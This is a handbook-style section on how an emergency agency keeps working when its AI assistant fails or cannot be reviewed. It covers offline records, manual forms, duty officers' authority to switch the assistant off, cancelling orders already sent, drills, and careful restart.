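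### Working without the assistant

A fallback procedure sets out how the team will continue when the assistant fails or nobody can review its output. It has to reduce the number of tasks the team takes on. If a task takes five minutes to review but 15 minutes to do by hand, three people who could review 36 tasks an hour can complete only 12 by hand. The agency should decide beforehand which tasks to do first, probably those about rescue, evacuation, medical care and safe water.

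1. **Keep documents offline.** Each office keeps paper copies and a laptop with maps, emergency plans, phone numbers, radio channels, shelter details and the register of care homes. Every page carries the date on which someone last checked it. One named person updates the set each month and again when forecasters warn of a storm.

2. **Use manual forms.** A one-page form asks for the place, the time of the observation, who made it, what they saw, what people need and what remains unknown. It also needs space for details such as a broken bridge. A wall chart lists every district, including those with no reports.

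3. **Let the duty officer switch the assistant off.** The officer on each shift can do this without asking a manager, and a named deputy can do it if the officer is unavailable. Kerr County's top two emergency officials were both asleep when the flood arrived, so this power shouldn't depend on one senior person. The written triggers might be a serious error, a road feed more than two hours old, urgent items waiting more than ten minutes or a shift with no qualified reviewer. The officer may stop route advice but keep translation running.

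4. **Stop what is already in progress.** Switching off the screen may not cancel orders that an agent has already sent. The officer needs a list of them, and someone has to call the drivers. Drafts still waiting for review expire, so that nobody approves them by mistake the next morning.

5. **Practise without it.** Several times a year, the team runs part of an exercise with the assistant off, including on a night shift and with new staff. The organisers record how long the work takes and which errors people make. If the team can't manage its 12 priority tasks an hour, it needs more staff, a shorter list or simpler forms. The practice also helps to keep manual skills alive.

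6. **Restart carefully.** Staff enter the paper forms before anyone asks the assistant a question, using the time of each observation and not the time of typing. Otherwise, the assistant would have no record of the hours when it was off and might treat the last road report before the failure as current. A reviewer then compares its first few answers with the wall chart before the team relies on it again.
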